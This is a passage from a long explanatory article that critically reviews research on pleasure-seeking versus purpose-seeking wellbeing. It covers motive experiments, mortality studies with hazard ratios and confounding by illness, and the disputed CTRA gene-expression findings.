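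|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect | Rose | – | – | Rose |
| Negative affect | Fell | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Carefreeness | Rose | – | Rose | Rose |
| Vitality | Rose | – | Rose | Rose |
| Life satisfaction | Rose | – | – | – |
| Meaning | – | Rose | – | – |
| Elevating experience | – | – | – | Rose |

The hedonic group improved on five outcomes immediately and three later, while the eudaimonic group improved on two immediately and five later. Huta and Ryan concluded that pursuing pleasure brings more benefits in the short term and pursuing growth brings more after three months.

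The short-term half of this claim has reasonable support. Positive affect and carefreeness rose significantly more in the hedonic group than in the eudaimonic group, and Huta and Ryan had predicted both differences. Neither difference would pass a strict correction for comparing the groups on seven outcomes, though carefreeness would come close. The students also knew what kind of activity they were meant to add, which may have influenced their ratings. Some of the hedonic group's extra energy may have come from more sleep.

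The evidence that pursuing growth has delayed benefits is much weaker. Three of the eudaimonic group's five improvements at three months (lower negative affect, more carefreeness and more vitality) also appeared in the hedonic group. There was no control group, so both groups might have improved for an unrelated reason, such as a lighter part of the academic year. The other two measures, positive affect and elevating experience, improved significantly only in the eudaimonic group. As with the evidence that Ryff's scales have different correlates, this doesn't show that the difference itself was significant, and Huta and Ryan report direct comparisons between the groups only for the end of the programme.

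Only 38 of the 59 students in the hedonic group and 33 of the 54 in the eudaimonic group answered the final questionnaire. Those who dropped out had resembled the others at the start, but students who got more from the programme may still have been more willing to reply. With so few people left, the groups' average changes would have to differ by about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a real advantage for either group. Chance alone is unlikely to explain all the improvements, since 15 of the table's 28 tests were significant and only one or two would be expected by chance. But chance could easily change a count of significant results from five to three.

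It is also unclear what would cause a delayed benefit, because by three months the students' motives had, on average, returned to their starting levels. Huta and Ryan therefore looked at students who had kept up the pursuit. In the eudaimonic group, students whose eudaimonic motives were still raised had gained more meaning (a correlation of 0.59) and more elevating experience (0.45), but less carefreeness (−0.43). So eudaimonic activity probably didn't make that group more carefree. In the hedonic group, students who were still seeking more pleasure had gained more positive affect (0.52) and life satisfaction (0.40). The benefits of pleasure may have faded in this group mainly because most students stopped pursuing it as much.

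Lin and Chan (2020), in *The Associations Between Happiness Motives and Well-Being in China*, summarise two later studies that also fit poorly with a simple contrast between quick pleasure and slow growth. Among adults who had completed a cardiac rehabilitation programme, hedonic motives at the start were unrelated to hedonic wellbeing at that point but correlated with it three months later. In Japan, Asano and colleagues found that students whose pleasure motives had increased reported more positive affect and more meaning after two months, whereas an increase in comfort motives predicted neither. Neither study assigned people to activities, so neither replicates the experiment. They suggest that the benefits of pleasure can last, and that results for "hedonic motives" may depend on how much of the score comes from comfort motives.

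### Diaries of good deeds and indulgence

In 2008, Michael Steger, Todd Kashdan and Shigehiro Oishi measured behaviour instead of motives. Live Science's *Study: Doing Good Makes You Feel Good* describes how 65 undergraduates recorded each day for three weeks how often they had done things on a list of pleasure-seeking behaviours and a list of meaningful activities. They also reported how happy they felt and how much purpose their lives had. Students who did more meaningful things were happier and felt more purpose, while pleasure-seeking made no difference to happiness. Steger's team thought students might feel guilty about admitting to some of the pleasures, so they reworded the questions, repeated the study for four weeks with a new group, and got the same results.

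The team also tested whether happiness or doing good came first, and found that students became happier after doing something good. According to Huta and Ryan, the benefits lasted into the next day. Such a fairly quick benefit from eudaimonic activity seems to contradict the pager study, in which seeking growth was almost unrelated to mood at the time.

The contents of the lists may explain the difference. The meaningful activities included volunteering, expressing gratitude and listening carefully to someone else's point of view. These involve other people and are often pleasant, unlike revising for an exam, which people could easily do for eudaimonic reasons. The pleasures included eating to excess and getting drunk. Huta and Ryan point out that such items measure poor self-control as well as pleasure. Getting drunk is also unlikely to make the next day better. Replacing these items with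 a good meal and an evening of dancing might have produced a different result.

Researchers who use lists also have to assume that everyone does an activity for the same reason. A student might volunteer because her friends will be there, or watch a film because she is studying how directors use silence. Huta and Ryan say they tried lists in their early work and gave them up because people's motives for the same activity varied so much. The motives scale has the opposite problem, since people can say they are pursuing excellence while doing very little about it.

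In *An exploration of the well-being benefits of hedonic and eudaimonic behaviour*, Henderson, Knight and Richardson (2013) also used a diary, in which 105 people recorded instances of both kinds of behaviour. But the participants completed the wellbeing measures before they began the diary. A correlation between wellbeing and the recorded behaviour could mean that happier people go on to behave differently, or that both reflect long-standing habits, but it could not show that the behaviour made anyone happier.

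### Motives and wellbeing among Chinese students

Most research on these motives comes from Western countries. Lin and Chan surveyed 301 Chinese university students online, using a revised scale with six hedonic and five eudaimonic items. After they adjusted for age, gender, perceived social status and the other kind of motive, eudaimonic motives predicted life satisfaction (standardised coefficient β = 0.41) and meaning in life (β = 0.43), but hedonic motives predicted neither.

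In a second sample of 526 students, eudaimonic motives again correlated with life satisfaction (0.32) and meaning (0.44), but this time hedonic motives had weak negative correlations with both (−0.11 and −0.15). Separating pleasure from comfort would hardly have changed the result, since the two correlated at 0.83.

Lin and Chan suggest that Chinese culture values self-improvement and social obligation above personal enjoyment, so people who often seek pleasure may feel guilty or face disapproval. This is plausible, but they surveyed no other country, and their students rated how often they had each motive, not how strongly. More importantly, they didn't measure mood. In the American studies, hedonic motives were most closely related to positive affect and carefreeness, so Lin and Chan left out the outcomes most likely to show a benefit from pleasure-seeking.

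These predictions don't establish causation, because each group of students answered all the questions on one occasion. The same coefficient would appear if satisfied students had more energy for self-improvement, or if supportive parents made students both ambitious and content. The statistical adjustment doesn't rule out either possibility. Lin and Chan propose that eudaimonic motives work by satisfying the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, but their evidence for this also comes from a single survey.

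The wish to look good may also influence these results. Lin and Chan give figures from an unpublished study of 319 Chinese students, in which a measure of socially desirable answering correlated at 0.19 with eudaimonic motives and −0.14 with hedonic ones. Even if this measure correlated at 0.5 with life satisfaction, it would add only about 0.10 (0.19 × 0.5) to the correlation between eudaimonic motives and satisfaction, too little to explain the 0.42 found in the first survey. By the same calculation, it could produce a correlation of −0.07 between hedonic motives and satisfaction, which is most of the −0.11 found in the second survey. That negative correlation may therefore mostly reflect people's reluctance to admit to seeking pleasure.

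### Do people who pursue both fare best?

Seligman proposed in 2002 that a "full life", rich in both pleasure and meaning, is more satisfying than a life with only one of them or an "empty" life with neither. Christopher Peterson and colleagues found support for this in 2005, using a questionnaire about people's general approach to life. Huta and Ryan tested the idea in all four of their studies by splitting students into four groups at the middle score on each motive.

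In all four studies, students high in both hedonic and eudaimonic motives reported more vitality and elevating experience than students low in both. In three, they also reported more positive affect and meaning. Compared with students high only in eudaimonic motives, they reported more positive affect and carefreeness in the two largest studies. Compared with students high only in hedonic motives, they reported more elevating experience in three studies and more meaning in two. They were never significantly worse off than any other group.

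This pattern would appear even if combining the two motives had no extra effect. If hedonic motives go with good mood and eudaimonic motives go with meaning, people with both motives will tend to have both good mood and meaning. In Huta and Ryan's first study, positive affect averaged 4.20 among students low in both motives, 4.66 among those high only in eudaimonic motives and 5.02 among those high only in hedonic ones. If the two differences simply added up, students high in both should have averaged 5.48 (4.20 + 0.46 + 0.82), but they averaged 5.17. Across the four studies, the average for positive affect or meaning among people high in both motives was higher than this kind of sum in three cases and lower in five. Pursuing both seems to bring the benefits of each, with no consistent extra benefit.

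Some of the advantage may also come from a habit of choosing high numbers on rating scales. A student with this habit would land in the "full life" group and give higher ratings of energy, awe and meaning. She would also give higher ratings of negative feelings, and negative affect was the only outcome on which the full and empty groups didn't differ in any study.

Huta and Ryan's experiment can't show whether combining both kinds of activity works better than either alone, because no participants were assigned to add both. The results do suggest that combining them takes some effort. During the ten days, students who added eudaimonic activities became less hedonic in their motives generally, and students who added hedonic activities became less eudaimonic, although neither group knew about the other. Activities that serve both motives, such as the pianist's practice, would avoid that trade-off.

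## Does purpose predict health and survival better than feeling good?

Most of the evidence so far compares people's answers on one scale with their answers on another, so a good mood or a habit of choosing high numbers could raise both scores. Death records don't depend on how people answer questions, so researchers have asked thousands of people about their purpose, mood or satisfaction and then tracked who died. People with more purpose tend to live longer, and so do people who feel good. It is much less clear that purpose is the better predictor, because few studies have measured both in the same people.

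### Reading a hazard ratio

A *hazard* is the rate at which people who are still alive die over a short period, and a *hazard ratio* is one group's hazard divided by another's. Suppose that in one year 20 of every 1,000 seventy-year-olds with average purpose die, compared with 17 of every 1,000 with high purpose. The hazard ratio is 17/20, or 0.85, and the difference is three deaths per 1,000. Perhaps two of every 1,000 forty-year-olds die in a year, so at that age the same ratio would mean a difference of only 0.3 deaths per 1,000. A researcher who used the high-purpose group as the reference would report the same result as 20/17, or 1.18.

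*Association Between Life Purpose and Mortality Among US Adults Older Than 50* (Alimujiang, Wiensch and colleagues, 2019) used data from the Health and Retirement Study, in which 6,985 Americans over 50 answered seven of Ryff's purpose items in 2006. By 2010, 776 of them had died. People with the lowest purpose (an average below 3 on a scale from 1 to 6) had 2.43 times the hazard of death of people with the maximum score (95% interval 1.57–3.75). The estimate is adjusted for demographic differences, health, habits such as smoking, and seven psychological measures, including positive affect and depression.

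In the lowest group, 83 of 300 people died (28%), compared with 17 of 422 in the highest (4%). Much of this gap must come from differences in age and health. The adjusted ratio gives a fairer comparison. If people like those in the highest group had the lowest purpose instead, the expected share of deaths would be:

1 − (1 − 0.040)^2.43 = 0.095, or 9.5%

The difference is about 5.5 percentage points, or 55 deaths per 1,000 people over roughly four years. This figure is approximate, partly because the published ratio uses survey weights and the counts don't. The difference is large, but it compares two extreme groups that together make up only a tenth of the sample.

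### Why ratios from separate studies don't settle the question

*Purpose in Life and Its Relationship to All-Cause Mortality and Cardiovascular Events* (Cohen, Bavishi and Rozanski, 2016) pooled ten studies with more than 136,000 participants. According to PsyPost's *people who live for something live longer*, the participants were mostly American and Japanese and averaged 67 years old, and 14,500 of them died over about seven years of follow-up. *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate?* gives the pooled ratio for higher versus lower purpose as 0.83 (0.75–0.91).

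Meta-analyses also link good feeling to lower mortality. Chida and Steptoe (2008) found this association for positive wellbeing across 35 studies. According to Ryff and colleagues, a later meta-analysis by Martín-María and colleagues (2017) found that happier adults had lower mortality independently of confounding factors. Reviews of hedonic wellbeing have generally found a stronger link among healthy people than among people who were already ill.

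Comparing such ratios is a poor way to rank purpose and happiness, because most of the underlying studies measured only one aspect of wellbeing. The ratios therefore come from different people, and they often use different units. For example, Alimujiang and colleagues' 2.43 compares their lowest group with their highest, while one MIDUS study found a ratio of 0.85 per standard deviation of purpose. If the lowest group averaged about 2.6, the two groups were about 3.6 standard deviations apart. Over that distance, the MIDUS ratio compounds to 0.56, or 1.8 for the lowest group relative to the highest, so the two results differ much less than they seem to.

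The public health review suggests that purpose and meaning in life may relate differently to mortality. It compares a study of purpose, which found a ratio of 0.60 per standard deviation, with a study of meaning in life, which found an odds ratio of 0.97 (0.93–1.01). However, the second study's interval is so narrow for a sample of 1,361 people that its ratio is probably per point on the scale, and a small effect per point could still be a substantial effect per standard deviation. The second study also adjusted for how people rated their own health, which often changes the result considerably.

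Studies also use different questions to measure purpose. Alimujiang and colleagues note that six of the nine mortality studies in Cohen and colleagues' analysis relied on a single question. In Japan, researchers asked whether people had *ikigai*, "something to live for, the joy and goal of living", which is about joy as much as purpose. The choice of items matters even within one scale. Pfund, Olaru and colleagues (2024) separated a "purposeful" factor from a "purposeless" one and found that the two predicted some outcomes to different degrees.

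### Purpose and feeling good in the same model

A fairer comparison puts both kinds of wellbeing in one model, so that the people, follow-up and covariates (the other variables held constant) are the same. *Purpose in Life as a Predictor of Mortality Across Adulthood* (Hill and Turiano, 2014) reports this comparison for 6,163 MIDUS participants, 569 of whom died within 14 years. The model adjusted for age, sex, race, education, retirement and positive relations with others. The hazard ratio per standard deviation was 0.85 for purpose (0.78–0.93), 0.96 for positive affect (0.86–1.07) and 1.09 for negative affect (0.99–1.22).

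Only purpose was a significant predictor, and Hill and Turiano concluded that indicators of emotional wellbeing can't explain its benefits. That conclusion is reasonable given the ratio of 0.85 for purpose, but it doesn't establish that purpose predicts survival *better* than good feeling does. The gap between 0.85 and the 0.96 for positive affect is at most about 1.7 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold for significance. The model also splits good feeling into positive and negative affect. Someone one standard deviation higher in positive affect and one lower in negative affect has an expected ratio of 0.96/1.09, or 0.88, which is close to the 0.85 for purpose.

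The three purpose items were less reliable (alpha = 0.36) than the positive affect scale (alpha = 0.91). Random measurement error usually pulls a ratio towards 1, so a more reliable purpose scale might have predicted death more strongly.

On the other hand, Hill and Turiano did not adjust for health. A woman with advanced heart failure might well live one day at a time and feel that she has done all there is to do in life. Her illness would then both lower her purpose score and raise her risk of death. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the item about not wandering aimlessly through life, which illness affects less obviously, predicted death about as well as the other two items.

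Martela, Laitinen and Hakulinen (2024), in *Which Predicts Longevity Better*, compared purpose with life satisfaction in the same survey. They followed 5,993 people for 23 years, during which 1,857 died, and added covariates in stages. All ratios are per standard deviation and come from models that include both purpose and life satisfaction.

| Covariates | Life satisfaction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
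| None | 1.09 (1.04–1.14) | 0.73 (0.70–0.77) |
| Age, gender, ethnicity, education, marital status | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) | 0.93 (0.88–0.97) |
| Also smoking, alcohol, weight, chronic conditions | 0.88 (0.83–0.92) | 0.94 (0.89–0.98) |
| Also self-rated health | 0.95 (0.90–1.00) | 0.94 (0.89–0.98) |

The first row mainly reflects age. Older people tend to be more satisfied, score lower on this purpose scale, and die sooner. Once the model includes age and other demographic differences, life satisfaction is clearly the stronger predictor. It loses that advantage only when the model also includes self-rated health.

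Martela and colleagues call purpose the more robust predictor because its ratio barely changes after the second row. But that ratio indicates only a weak association, and in the last row it is nearly the same as the ratio for life satisfaction (0.94 and 0.95). The abstract's statement that purpose "remained a slightly more robust predictor" while life satisfaction became "only marginally significant" is based on this small difference.

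The life satisfaction score also makes the comparison hard to interpret. It averages people's ratings of their life overall, work, family relationships and health, so a quarter of it is a judgement about health. That could explain much of the score's strength in the second row and its decline in the fourth. A cleaner test would leave out the health rating.

Both MIDUS studies used the same three purpose items, but the ratio was 0.85 over 14 years and 0.93 over 23 years with demographic covariates. The studies differed in which other kinds of wellbeing they held constant, and the longer follow-up may also matter. Illness that people already had when they answered should mostly cause deaths early in the follow-up, so its influence would fade with time. The influence of purpose itself would also fade if people's sense of purpose changed over two decades.

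Purpose has no consistent advantage in studies of other groups either. Schilling, Wettstein and Wahl (2022), in *Associations of Wellbeing Levels, Changes, and Within-Person Variability With Late-Life All-Cause Mortality*, measured three hedonic and four eudaimonic indicators in 124 Germans aged 87 to 97 who lived alone. Neither purpose nor any of the hedonic indicators predicted how long people lived. Only autonomy did, and people who felt more autonomous died sooner. The researchers suggest that accepting dependence may help people survive at that age. With so few participants and 21 predictors (the level, trend and variability of each indicator), the result could easily be due to chance.

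Ryff and colleagues reviewed studies that included both kinds of wellbeing and looked at a wider range of health outcomes. They concluded that the two generally have independent associations with health of about the same size. In MIDUS, however, hedonic wellbeing was the stronger predictor of insomnia and of metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes. In the Gallup World Poll, eudaimonic wellbeing was more closely related to how healthy people felt, but that study measured it with seven items and hedonic wellbeing with only two. The longer scale was probably more reliable, which would have given eudaimonic wellbeing an advantage.

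### Does illness come first?

Illness can make people unhappy or take away their purpose, and it can also kill them. Wellbeing can therefore be associated with survival even if it has no effect on it. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 people are ill. Half of the ill people are unhappy, compared with one in ten of the others. Over ten years, 40% of the ill people and 10% of the others die, whatever their mood. As a result, about 27% of the unhappy people die, compared with about 14% of the rest.

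| | Ill | Well | Total | Deaths in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy | 100 | 80 | 180 | 48 (27%) |
| Happy | 100 | 720 | 820 | 112 (14%) |

Unhappy people die at about twice the rate of happy people, but only because more of them are ill. A researcher who compares people in similar health will find no difference in death rates.

But suppose the unhappiness came first, and made 100 of the 180 unhappy people ill, while only 100 of the 820 happy people fell ill. The table would be identical, and adjusting for illness would again remove the association. This time the adjustment would hide a real effect, because unhappiness would kill people by making them ill. Epidemiologists call this *over-adjustment*. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from the table alone, so they need to know whether illness or unhappiness came first.

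This problem is central to the most prominent study to find no effect of happiness. *Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?* (Liu, Floud and colleagues, 2016) used the Million Women Study in the United Kingdom. According to the World Database of Happiness's *Liu et al. (2015a)*, the study recruited 1.3 million women aged 50 to 69 and asked how often they felt happy, from "rarely/never" to "most of the time". After the researchers adjusted for health, smoking, and other lifestyle and socio-economic factors, happiness no longer predicted death over ten years.

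The University of Oxford's announcement that earlier studies "had simply confused cause and effect" goes further than the results do. As Ryff and colleagues point out, happiness did predict lower mortality when the model left out self-rated health. Adjusting for self-rated health is needed if a woman rates her health as poor because she has symptoms her doctor hasn't diagnosed. But her rating may also reflect a low mood, or damage that years of unhappiness have done to her health. Liu and colleagues' result shows that a woman's happiness adds little to a prediction of her survival that already accounts for her health, habits and circumstances, but it can't rule out that being happy in her thirties and forties helped keep her healthy until the study began.

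The same standard should apply to purpose. Because of this dispute, Martela and colleagues added self-rated health separately, and found that purpose still predicted death. This is the best argument that purpose has some advantage, since happiness was no longer associated with death in the Million Women Study after a similar adjustment. But the two studies differ in sex, country, age range and covariates, and within MIDUS the final ratios for purpose and life satisfaction are almost the same.

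In two large American surveys, Friedman and Teas (2023) found in *Self-Rated Health and Mortality* that the strength of the link between self-rated health and death depended on people's sense of purpose. A single ratio for purpose may therefore average over healthy and unhealthy people for whom purpose matters to different degrees.

Other long-term studies that Ryff and colleagues review suggest that health affects both kinds of wellbeing. Among people aged 62 to 101, better functional health predicted more positive affect later, but positive affect did not predict changes in health. In MIDUS, purpose and self-rated health each predicted the other.

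Alimujiang and colleagues tested for reverse causation in two ways. When they excluded the 53 deaths in the first year, the ratio between the lowest and highest purpose groups fell only from 2.43 to 2.24. When they included only the 1,774 people with no chronic disease at the start, the ratio was 1.41, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 3.39. The researchers take both results as evidence that illness doesn't explain the association. The first result is fairly good evidence that people who were already close to death don't explain it, but one year is too short to rule out slower illnesses. The second is too imprecise to support any conclusion, because only 79 of the healthy people died.

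Education, like illness, may affect both wellbeing and survival. In the same study, 36% of the people who died had not finished high school, compared with 22% of the others. Limited schooling can leave people with worse jobs, less control over their plans and shorter lives. Researchers can adjust for education, but less easily for temperament or for genes that influence both wellbeing and longevity.

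*Outcome-wide* studies, which test many outcomes in one analysis, can account better for the order of events. *Sense of Purpose in Life and Subsequent Physical, Behavioral, and Psychosocial Health* followed Americans over 50 for four years and adjusted for health and purpose in an earlier wave of the survey. Those health measurements came before the purpose score being tested, so they can't be effects of it, which greatly reduces the risk of over-adjustment. The quarter of people with the most purpose still had a lower risk of death, stroke, lung disease and cognitive impairment than the quarter with the least, but not of cancer or diabetes. This is probably the strongest observational evidence that purpose itself matters, although it doesn't show whether happiness would have predicted these outcomes equally well.

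### Dementia and depression

Much of the research on specific diseases concerns purpose. In the Rush Memory and Aging Project, an American study of older people, those with more purpose were less likely to have developed Alzheimer's disease seven years later. Early brain disease could produce this association by making it harder to plan and pursue goals years before a diagnosis. Hedonic wellbeing is similarly associated with a lower risk of other diseases, including stroke and coronary heart disease. In one study, volunteers with more positive feelings were less likely to develop a cold after researchers exposed them to the virus, so the cold, at least, could not have caused the difference in mood.

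*Purpose in life and depressive symptoms*, the largest recent study, by Sutin, Luchetti and colleagues, was published online in December 2025 and analysed 72 samples with 531,038 participants from 39 countries. People with more purpose had fewer depressive symptoms in 71 of the samples. On average, symptoms were 0.32 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of purpose, after adjustment for age, sex, race, ethnicity and education. Purpose was associated about as strongly with low mood as with loss of interest.

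Sutin and colleagues also report that each additional standard deviation of purpose is associated with "about 90 %" lower likelihood of severe distress. But their odds ratio is 0.53, which means 47% lower odds. The 90% may come from inverting the ratio, since 1/0.53 is 1.89, or 89% higher odds for each standard deviation less purpose. If 10% of people with average purpose were severely distressed, the figure for people one standard deviation higher in purpose would be about 5.6%.

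The association is very consistent, but participants reported their purpose and symptoms at the same time. Depression commonly makes people feel that their lives are pointless, so the study can't show that purpose protects against it. The study also doesn't compare purpose with good feeling. Such a comparison would be biased toward good feeling, because low mood and loss of pleasure are symptoms of depression, and positive affect scales measure nearly the same experiences. In Keyes's MIDUS analysis, depressive symptoms were more closely related to emotional wellbeing than to psychological wellbeing.

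### Has raising purpose improved anyone's physical health?

A randomised trial would avoid both reverse causation and confounding, but none of these studies and reviews cites one that clearly shows that increasing purpose improves physical health. Alimujiang and colleagues call purpose a "modifiable risk factor", but as of 2019 they knew of no study that had tried to raise it and then measured the effect on disease, death or biological markers. They do mention programmes of volunteering, meditation and Fava's well-being therapy that improved purpose along with "various health outcomes". Ryff and colleagues cite two intervention studies, from 2017 and 2019, that reported changes in gene expression, but gene expression is a proposed mechanism rather than a health outcome.

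Even a programme that improved health might not show that purpose was responsible. One of the volunteering programmes, for older adults in Baltimore, was also designed to increase physical activity. If the volunteers became healthier, the reason could be the walking, the company or the purpose. Researchers could separate these only with a comparison group that got the same exercise and company from an activity its members did not find especially purposeful.

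A trial with death as its outcome would also have to be very large. If Hill and Turiano's ratio of 0.85 is entirely causal and a programme raises purpose by 0.3 standard deviations, the expected hazard ratio between two equal groups is 0.85^0.3, or 0.95. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to record about 13,000 deaths, nearly as many as in all the studies that Cohen and colleagues pooled. Trials of outcomes such as blood pressure, walking speed or hospital admissions are much more feasible, and they could include a second programme that aims to make people happier without giving them more purpose.

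## Does gene expression distinguish the two?

Wellbeing might affect health by changing the activity of genes in immune cells. In 2013, a team led by Barbara Fredrickson and Steven Cole reported that hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing were associated with opposite patterns of gene activity, even though people who had more of one usually had more of the other. Nicholas Brown and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the result was an artefact of the method. The two groups argued in print until 2016.

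### Fifty-three genes in one score

Nearly all the cells in a person's body carry the same genes, but they differ in how much they use each one. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, usually as the first step in making a protein. *Gene expression* is the extent of this copying, and researchers estimate it by measuring how much of each gene's RNA is in a sample of cells.

Earlier studies had repeatedly found that the immune cells of people who were poor, isolated or seriously ill expressed genes for inflammation more, and genes for antiviral defence and antibodies less. Researchers call this pattern the *conserved transcriptional response to adversity* (CTRA). They think it evolved because threat and conflict used to bring wounds and bacterial infections, while friendly contact brought viruses. According to *Human Social Genomics*, purely symbolic or anticipated threats can now keep the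 response going for long periods, which probably promotes diseases such as type 2 diabetes and atherosclerosis and weakens resistance to viruses.

The CTRA score combines the activity of 53 genes, with 19 inflammatory genes counting positively and 31 antiviral and three antibody genes counting negatively. Suppose a man's inflammatory genes are all 5% more active than average, his antiviral genes 2% less active, and his antibody genes average. His score is (19 × 5 + 31 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 53, or about 3% above average. Someone else could get the same score from less active antiviral genes alone, so people with equal scores may have quite different immune activity.

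### The 2013 study

In *A functional genomic perspective on human well-being*, Fredrickson, Grewen and colleagues (2013) took blood from 80 healthy adults aged 35 to 64 in North Carolina. The participants had also completed the Mental Health Continuum–Short Form. Its three emotional items gave a hedonic score, and its other 11 items gave a eudaimonic score. The scores correlated at 0.79 with each other, and each correlated at about −0.67 with depressive symptoms.

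The researchers ran a separate regression for each gene. The predictors included the two wellbeing scores, age, sex, race, weight, smoking, drinking, recent minor illness and eight markers of the mix of cell types in the blood. They then averaged the 53 coefficients for each kind of wellbeing, after reversing the sign of those for the antiviral and antibody genes.

With the other kind of wellbeing held constant, CTRA expression was about 2% higher for each additional standard deviation of hedonic wellbeing (p = 0.0047) and about 2% lower for each additional standard deviation of eudaimonic wellbeing (p = 0.0045). Fredrickson and colleagues suggested that the human genome may be more sensitive than conscious feelings to differences between kinds of wellbeing.

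The two associations came largely from different genes. Hedonic wellbeing was associated with higher expression of the inflammatory genes, and eudaimonic wellbeing with higher expression of the antiviral ones.

Even if both associations are real, they don't mean that happy people have unhealthy gene expression. The two associations cancel out for someone one standard deviation higher in both kinds of wellbeing, and total wellbeing was unrelated to CTRA expression. If we ignore the other predictors, someone who is one standard deviation happier, and has the extra meaning in life that typically accompanies being happier, would have only about 0.4% more CTRA expression. Fredrickson and colleagues also warned against treating the two kinds of wellbeing as a trade-off.

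### How correlated predictors get opposite signs

When two predictors are highly correlated, a regression can easily give them coefficients with opposite signs. In standardised form, the hedonic coefficient is:

hedonic coefficient = (r_HG − r_EG × r_HE) / (1 − r_HE²)

Here H is hedonic wellbeing, E is eudaimonic wellbeing and G is the gene score. In an invented example, the gene score correlates at −0.10 with hedonic and −0.25 with eudaimonic wellbeing, so both go with healthier gene expression. If the two kinds of wellbeing correlate at 0.79, the coefficients are:

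hedonic: (−0.10 + 0.25 × 0.79) / (1 − 0.79²) = 0.26

eudaimonic: (−0.25 + 0.10 × 0.79) / (1 − 0.79²) = −0.45

The hedonic coefficient is positive even though happier people have lower gene scores. Their scores are not as low as the amount of meaning they report would predict, and the regression attributes the difference to happiness.

Opposite signs are also common by chance. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients much more precisely than the difference, so if one is overestimated, the other is probably underestimated. If neither kind of wellbeing were related to gene expression, the coefficients would still have opposite signs about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for uncorrelated predictors. Because the two scores have a correlation of 0.79, 80 people also provide only about as much information on each coefficient as 30 people would if the scores were unrelated.

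In *Psychological Well-Being and the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity*, Fredrickson, Grewen and colleagues (2015) answered that correlated predictors make estimates less precise but don't bias them or make p-values too small. This is correct if the p-values are otherwise sound. Correlation between the predictors can explain why the coefficients had opposite signs, but not why both were statistically significant.

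### Arbitrary groupings and random numbers

Brown, MacDonald and colleagues (2014) raised the main challenge to the significance of the results in *A critical reanalysis of the relationship between genomics and well-being*. They first factor-analysed the participants' questionnaire answers. Several factor structures were plausible, but none matched the hedonic and eudaimonic scores that Fredrickson's team had used. With the best-fitting pair of factors, the associations with gene expression were almost twice as large as those published.

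Brown and colleagues then divided the 14 items into two groups in all 8,191 possible ways and repeated the gene analysis each time. Most of these groupings have no psychological meaning. For example, one might put happiness, social contribution and growth in one group and everything else in the other. Yet 69.2% of the groupings gave significant results for both groups of items, when they expected 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). They still found very large numbers of significant results after replacing the participants' answers with random numbers.

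In a published reply, *Errors in the Brown et al. critical reanalysis*, Cole and Fredrickson (2014) objected that estimating a false-positive rate requires repeated random samples, not regroupings of the same answers. They are right, because all 8,191 groupings used the same people and the same 14 answers. If even one item happened to be related to the gene score, thousands of groupings would show the association too. The expected figure of 0.25% is also too low, because it treats the two tests as independent. For two scores that correlate at 0.79, chance alone would make both coefficients significant about 2% of the time.

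But the regrouping undermines the original interpretation. If most arbitrary groupings produce significant results, a significant result for the hedonic and eudaimonic groups is no evidence that the items should be divided that way. Springer and colleagues found support for a similar conclusion about Ryff's scales when they regrouped her items by position and scoring direction.

*More Questions than Answers* (Brown, MacDonald and colleagues, 2016) describes a more basic error that other critics found. The original method treated the 53 gene coefficients as independent evidence, although they all came from the same people. *Self-Contained Statistical Analysis of Gene Sets* explains that researchers can't assume genes in one set are independent, because they often share a biological function. For instance, an infection could raise the expression of many of a person's antiviral genes together.

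If chance errors in the 53 coefficients correlate at only 0.2 on average, the 53 genes provide as much information as fewer than five independent ones (53 / (1 + 52 × 0.2)). The true standard error would be 3.4 times what the method assumes, so a result that appeared to be three standard errors from zero would be less than one away. One remedy is to shuffle the wellbeing scores among the participants thousands of times, keeping each person's gene readings together, and see how often the shuffled data give an equally strong result. Another is a mixed-effect model, which analyses all the genes at once and allows for correlations among them. Cole and Fredrickson agreed that this would be reasonable.

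They also reported repeating the study with 122 new people and finding almost the same coefficients using the original method. The hedonic coefficient was 0.025, compared with 0.028 before, and the eudaimonic one was −0.021, compared with −0.028. The similar sizes are some evidence of a real effect. The matching signs are much weaker evidence, because scores this highly correlated would produce a positive hedonic coefficient and a negative eudaimonic one nearly 40% of the time by chance.

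### The new samples and the mixed-effect model

The 2015 paper analysed these 122 people with a mixed-effect model. Their hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing scores correlated at 0.74. A two-factor model fitted the questionnaire better than a one-factor model, so the two scores probably weren't measuring exactly the same thing. However, Brown and colleagues found little support for separate hedonic and eudaimonic factors in the same answers.

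The paper also combined the new sample with the first one, but didn't report the new model's results for the first sample alone. Brown and colleagues calculated them in 2016. They also reran the old and new analyses of that sample, leaving out one participant each time. Leaving out one man, who had answered either 0 or 5 to every item, changed the results substantially. In *Selective Data Analysis in Brown et al.'s Continued Critical Reanalysis*, Fredrickson (2016) then left him out of the combined sample.

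| Sample | People | Hedonic coefficient | Eudaimonic coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 76 | 0.54 (significant) | 0.14 (not significant) |
| First sample without one man | 75 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| New sample | 122 | 0.09 (p = 0.48) | −0.51 (p < 0.0001) |
| Combined | 198 | 0.07 (p = 0.08) | −0.12 (p = 0.007) |
| Combined without one man | 197 | 0.05 (p = 0.25) | −0.10 (p = 0.02) |

The coefficients for the combined sample seem to be on a different scale from those for the new sample. Their standard errors are about a third as large, and 76 extra people can't explain such a large drop. The signs and p-values of the combined-sample coefficients are still informative.

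With the new model, gene expression is associated only with hedonic wellbeing in the first sample and only with eudaimonic wellbeing in the new sample. The two samples' eudaimonic coefficients differ by about three times the standard error of the difference, although Fredrickson and colleagues' own test in the combined data found no significant difference between the samples.

The original method was just as sensitive to individual participants. One person had a value of 4 for a variable that should have been 0 or 1. Correcting it reduced the difference in CTRA expression between people very low and very high in hedonic wellbeing from 8.0% to 3.6%. Leaving out the man with the extreme answers then changed this difference to −8.8%, and the difference for eudaimonic wellbeing from −7.3% to +5.3%. Without him, the 2013 paper would presumably have reported that pleasure goes with healthier gene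 expression and meaning with less healthy expression.

Fredrickson replied that the eudaimonic association in the combined sample remains significant without this man, which is a good answer to the charge that one person produced the later result. She also replied that the first sample was too small to analyse on its own with the new model. This weakens the 2013 paper, which drew its conclusions from that sample alone.

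### What changed between the claims

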